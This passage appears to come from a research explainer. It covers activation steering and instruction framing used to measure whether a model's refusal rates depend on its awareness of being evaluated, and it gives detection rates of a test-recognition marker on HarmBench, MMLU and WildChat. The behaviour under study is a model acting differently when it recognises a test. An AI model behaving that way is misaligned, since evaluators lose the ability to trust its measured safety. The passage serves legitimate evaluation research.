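If steering the model towards treating a prompt as ordinary use makes it refuse fewer harmful requests, and steering it in a random direction does not, the original score probably depended on the model's awareness of being tested. Capability, prompt format and training are the same in every run, so they cannot explain the difference.

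Steering with a direction can increase a model's recognition of a test even if the direction predicts recognition badly. In the model with two activations, the probe direction was (0.32, 0.95), so format dominates the scores, but adding the direction still raises the activation for recognising a test by 0.32. The main danger is that it also raises the activation for answer options by 0.95, so a change in behaviour could come from either. The experiment assumes that steering affects behaviour only through awareness, and a direction that also contained some general caution would violate this assumption.

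Another assumption is that steering changes awareness enough to matter. Donnelly and colleagues' section sign is one way to check this. The table shows how often the sign appeared on three sets of prompts when the model was steered and when a sentence in the instructions described the situation instead.

| Condition | HarmBench | MMLU | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 5.0% | 99.7% | 14.8% |
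| Steered towards a test | 40.8% | 99.9% | 37.5% |
| Steered towards ordinary use | 0.2% | 90.6% | 0.9% |
| Told that this is an evaluation | 94.3% | 99.9% | 62.1% |
| Told that this is not an evaluation | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Told that it is deployed | 3.3% | 98.3% | 7.6% |

On MMLU, 90.6% of the replies still showed the sign after steering towards ordinary use. If the model behaved the same there, the evaluator would learn little, because the model's awareness had hardly changed. On HarmBench, the same steering removed the sign from only 4.8% of the replies. If the steering worked only through the recognition that the sign records, it could lower the refusal rate by at most 4.8 percentage points.

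Steering towards a test is more informative on HarmBench, since it added the sign to 35.8% of the replies. If it also raised the refusal rate by 9 points, and the added recognition caused the whole increase, then refusals rose by 9 ÷ 0.358, or about 25 points, among the newly recognised prompts. With 5% of prompts recognised in the unchanged model, awareness would contribute only about 1.3 points to its ordinary score. This calculation assumes that recognition has the same effect on all prompts and that the sign catches every case of it, though the sign probably misses some cases on safety prompts.

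Steering must also leave the model's ordinary skills intact. Heidari and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B returned empty replies when steered at some layers and strengths. A poorly designed scoring rule would count these replies as safe, as with failed attempts on AgentHarm. Testing the model on ordinary tasks under the same steering would reveal this problem.

The choice of framing also matters here, because the steering direction comes from contrasting prompts. Noël estimated that only 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all framings. An evaluator could therefore repeat the experiment with directions from several framings. If only one direction changes the refusal rate, the cause is probably specific to its framing's wording. An effect that appears with all of them is more likely to come from what they share, though that may still not be awareness.

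Changing the instructions is simpler than steering and doesn't require access to the model's activations, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack. In most of these cases, it also changed how often the section sign appeared by more than steering did. But the model may just obey the added sentence or find it suspicious, and the sentence's exact wording matters. When the model was told that it was deployed, the sign still appeared on 98.3% of MMLU questions, compared with 0.1% when it was told that this was not an evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a model can be deployed and under evaluation at the same time.
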